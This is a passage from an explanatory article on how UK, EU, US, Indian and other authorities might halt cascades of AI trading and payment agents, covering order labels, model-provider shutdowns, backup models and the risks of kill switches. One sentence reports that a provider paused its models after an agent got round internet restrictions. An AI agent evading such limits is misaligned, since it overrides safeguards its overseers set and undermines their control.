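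The Bank and the FCA also run an Artificial Intelligence Consortium with people from finance, technology and universities. Breeden says it is exploring governance and accountability for agents. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) state that members' views are not those of their institutions, the Bank or the FCA, so any support members gave to a kill switch would be advice rather than policy.

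Abroad, authorities have mostly directed their rules and guidance at individual firms. On 10 June the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the regulators of large economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. It said agents posed a distinct challenge to human oversight, Reuters reports. The 12 proposed practices include management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management, according to Business Quarter. The FSB has no legal power to halt a market, and its members decide how to apply what it publishes.

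In the US, CFTC staff said in December 2024 that existing rules applied to firms' use of AI. Norm Ai's *Lessons Learned from Financial Services Regulation for the Era of Advanced AI* reports that two former CFTC commissioners argued similarly in 2025 that rules should stay neutral about technology, even though AI would stretch them. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr asked for customers' explicit consent to each action. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or similar control on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes credit scoring of individuals but not trading or payments as such. Singapore's draft guidelines of November 2025 cover AI agents and also put the duties on each financial firm.

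### Which orders and payments come from agents?

A halt that applied only to AI agents would let people and conventional software keep trading, but the exchange would have to know which orders came from agents.

India has come closest to letting one body stop agents that belong to many firms. Under rules that its securities regulator issued in February 2025, orders from retail customers' trading algorithms must carry an identifier from the exchange, and the exchange must be able to use a kill switch on orders with a given identifier. Providers of "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user cannot see, must register as research analysts and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. An AI agent that sends orders through a broker's software link would presumably count as a black box algorithm. Since October 2024, China has required program traders to report details of their accounts,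 software and strategies before they trade.

In the EU and the UK, exchange members must mark algorithm-generated orders, and their reports must identify the algorithm behind a trade. But each firm assigns its own codes. If 400 firms ran the same vendor's agent, the exchange would receive 400 unrelated codes and could not tell from them that one model update had affected all the firms. CME requires futures orders to be marked as manual or automated. None of these rules requires a firm to name the AI model behind an order.

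Identification is even weaker for payments. An authorised UK payment app identifies itself to the customer's bank, but the bank can't tell whether the customer or an AI decided to pay. An agent that logs in with the customer's password leaves even less trace. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard launched their own schemes for recognising shopping agents, but these are commercial standards and don't cover ordinary bank transfers.

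UK authorities accept that this needs to change. Firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had, according to Business Quarter's account of the FPC's views. The FCA plans to work with industry and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority, and will extend its incident reporting to serious AI failures and near-misses, Legal 500 reports. The Treasury intends to consult on how payment regulation should adapt to agents, according to Breeden's speech. None of these plans yet obliges a bank to label an agent's payment.

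A useful label would name the agent's owner, the model provider and the model version. If exchanges halted labelled orders first, firms would have a reason to avoid the label. A firm could have an employee click "approve" on each of its agent's orders and submit them as manual. The label would therefore have to cover any order an agent chose, even if a person approved it.

### Switching off the model

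A model provider could stop many agents even if their orders carry no label. It can close an account, withdraw a faulty version of a model, or turn off tool use, which lets a model place orders and send payments. It also receives requests from all its customers, so it might notice thousands of agents reading the same report at the same time.

However, the provider may never learn whether a trade happened, because the customer's own software usually sends the order, and contracts may limit what the provider can read or keep. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no central switch, and the Bank of England notes that they are becoming more capable. A provider also cannot stop agents that use other companies' models. If one company supplied 400 of the thousand treasury agents, switching off its model at the start would still leave 600 agents able to move £3 billion.

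Governments have some power over providers. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. These powers are better suited to a lasting danger than to a cascade that is over in ten minutes.

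Financial supervisors can also act through a provider's customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets them, as a last resort, tell financial firms to suspend their use of a critical technology supplier. The first list of such suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the largest cloud providers but no company whose main business is AI models.

The UK's critical third parties regime lets regulators give directions to a supplier once the Treasury has designated it. No supplier had been designated when the Treasury Committee reported in January. The FPC says the regime would only partially address the risks of frontier AI, and the authorities are still assessing the systemic risks that AI providers pose. From 18 March 2027, firms must report their dependence on important suppliers in a common format. The reports should show which firms rely on the same company,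 but not what its agents are doing at a given moment.

Providers have also stopped their own systems. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models after an agent got round internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India. The Associated Press described this as a pause in training. The episode shows that a provider can treat tool use as something to stop separately, but it doesn't show that any bank or trading firm lost access to its agents.

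#### What happens to firms that rely on the model

A sudden stop can leave a transaction half finished. Suppose a dealer buys £50 million of shares from clients, and its agent starts selling index futures to protect the dealer against a fall in the market. If the model stops when the agent has sold half the futures, a 4% fall costs the dealer about £1 million.

The agent's existing orders may also stay on the exchange at old prices, where faster traders can take advantage of them. Many exchanges cancel a firm's orders if its connection drops, but that safeguard would not activate here because the firm's software is still connected and only the model has stopped responding. The firm needs its own rule that cancels open orders when this happens.

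Accidental outages show how widely the effects of a stop could spread. Breeden cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted firms around the world in 2024, and the FPC cites recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft. The Bank concluded from the outages that financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

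Keeping a backup model is sensible for an outage, but it works against a deliberate stop. A firm with a good backup would switch its agents to a second model within seconds, and they could resume selling. For a provider-level stop to hold, the provider would have to signal that the stop was deliberate, and firms would have to agree in advance not to switch.

### The argument over new powers

Opponents of new powers can point out that regulators can already restrict a firm, suspend a security or close a market, and that algorithmic trading rules already apply to AI. The FPC also still considers agents' role in systemically important functions small, although Business Quarter reports that 46% of full respondents to the UK survey had agents that act within defined restrictions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. A rule written today might not suit the technology that firms end up using.

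This is a good argument against a new regulator, but a weaker one against preparing a circuit breaker. Existing law gives officials plenty of authority, and the main thing missing is a trigger that works in seconds and covers deposits as well as shares. Waiting is also risky. Norm Ai reports that former CFTC commissioner Dan Berkovitz observed that the main US market laws followed crises because legislators find it hard to act beforehand. According to Business Quarter, the FPC prefers that safeguards develop as firms give agents more authority.

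A mistaken halt could also cause harm. On a volatile day, a clearing house, which guarantees trades between firms, may demand extra cash within an hour. If a halt blocked the payment, a solvent firm could default. Traders who could not hedge would also carry risks they had not chosen. Exempting approved payments would reduce the damage, as in the treasury fleet, but a breaker that spans several markets would also have to suspend the deadlines that fall during the halt. No exchange or bank can do that alone, which is a reason to involve a public authority.

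Critics also worry that firms will have less reason to pay for slower agents or varied risk rules if they expect the authorities to stop any cascade. The concern is reasonable, but a halt protects firms much less than a bailout does, because a firm that sold at the bottom before trading stopped still bears its loss. Regulators could further discourage firms from relying on halts by reviewing each one and charging its costs to firms whose agents had breached their limits.

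A single switch would be dangerous because an attacker who gained control of it could freeze payments across a country. Breeden's greatest worry is a cyberattack on core infrastructure. Separate switches at exchanges, banks and payment systems would be harder for an attacker to take over, and they could still follow the same published rule, much as every US exchange applies the same 7% threshold.

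That arrangement could work across borders without a world regulator, because each country would require its own institutions to follow the rule. Countries would still have to agree on what to measure and who may declare a halt. Milliken and Seers report that Bailey has called for more international cooperation on AI, especially with China. He proposes testing new models before and after release, which might reveal a shared weakness but would not stop agents that had already begun to sell.
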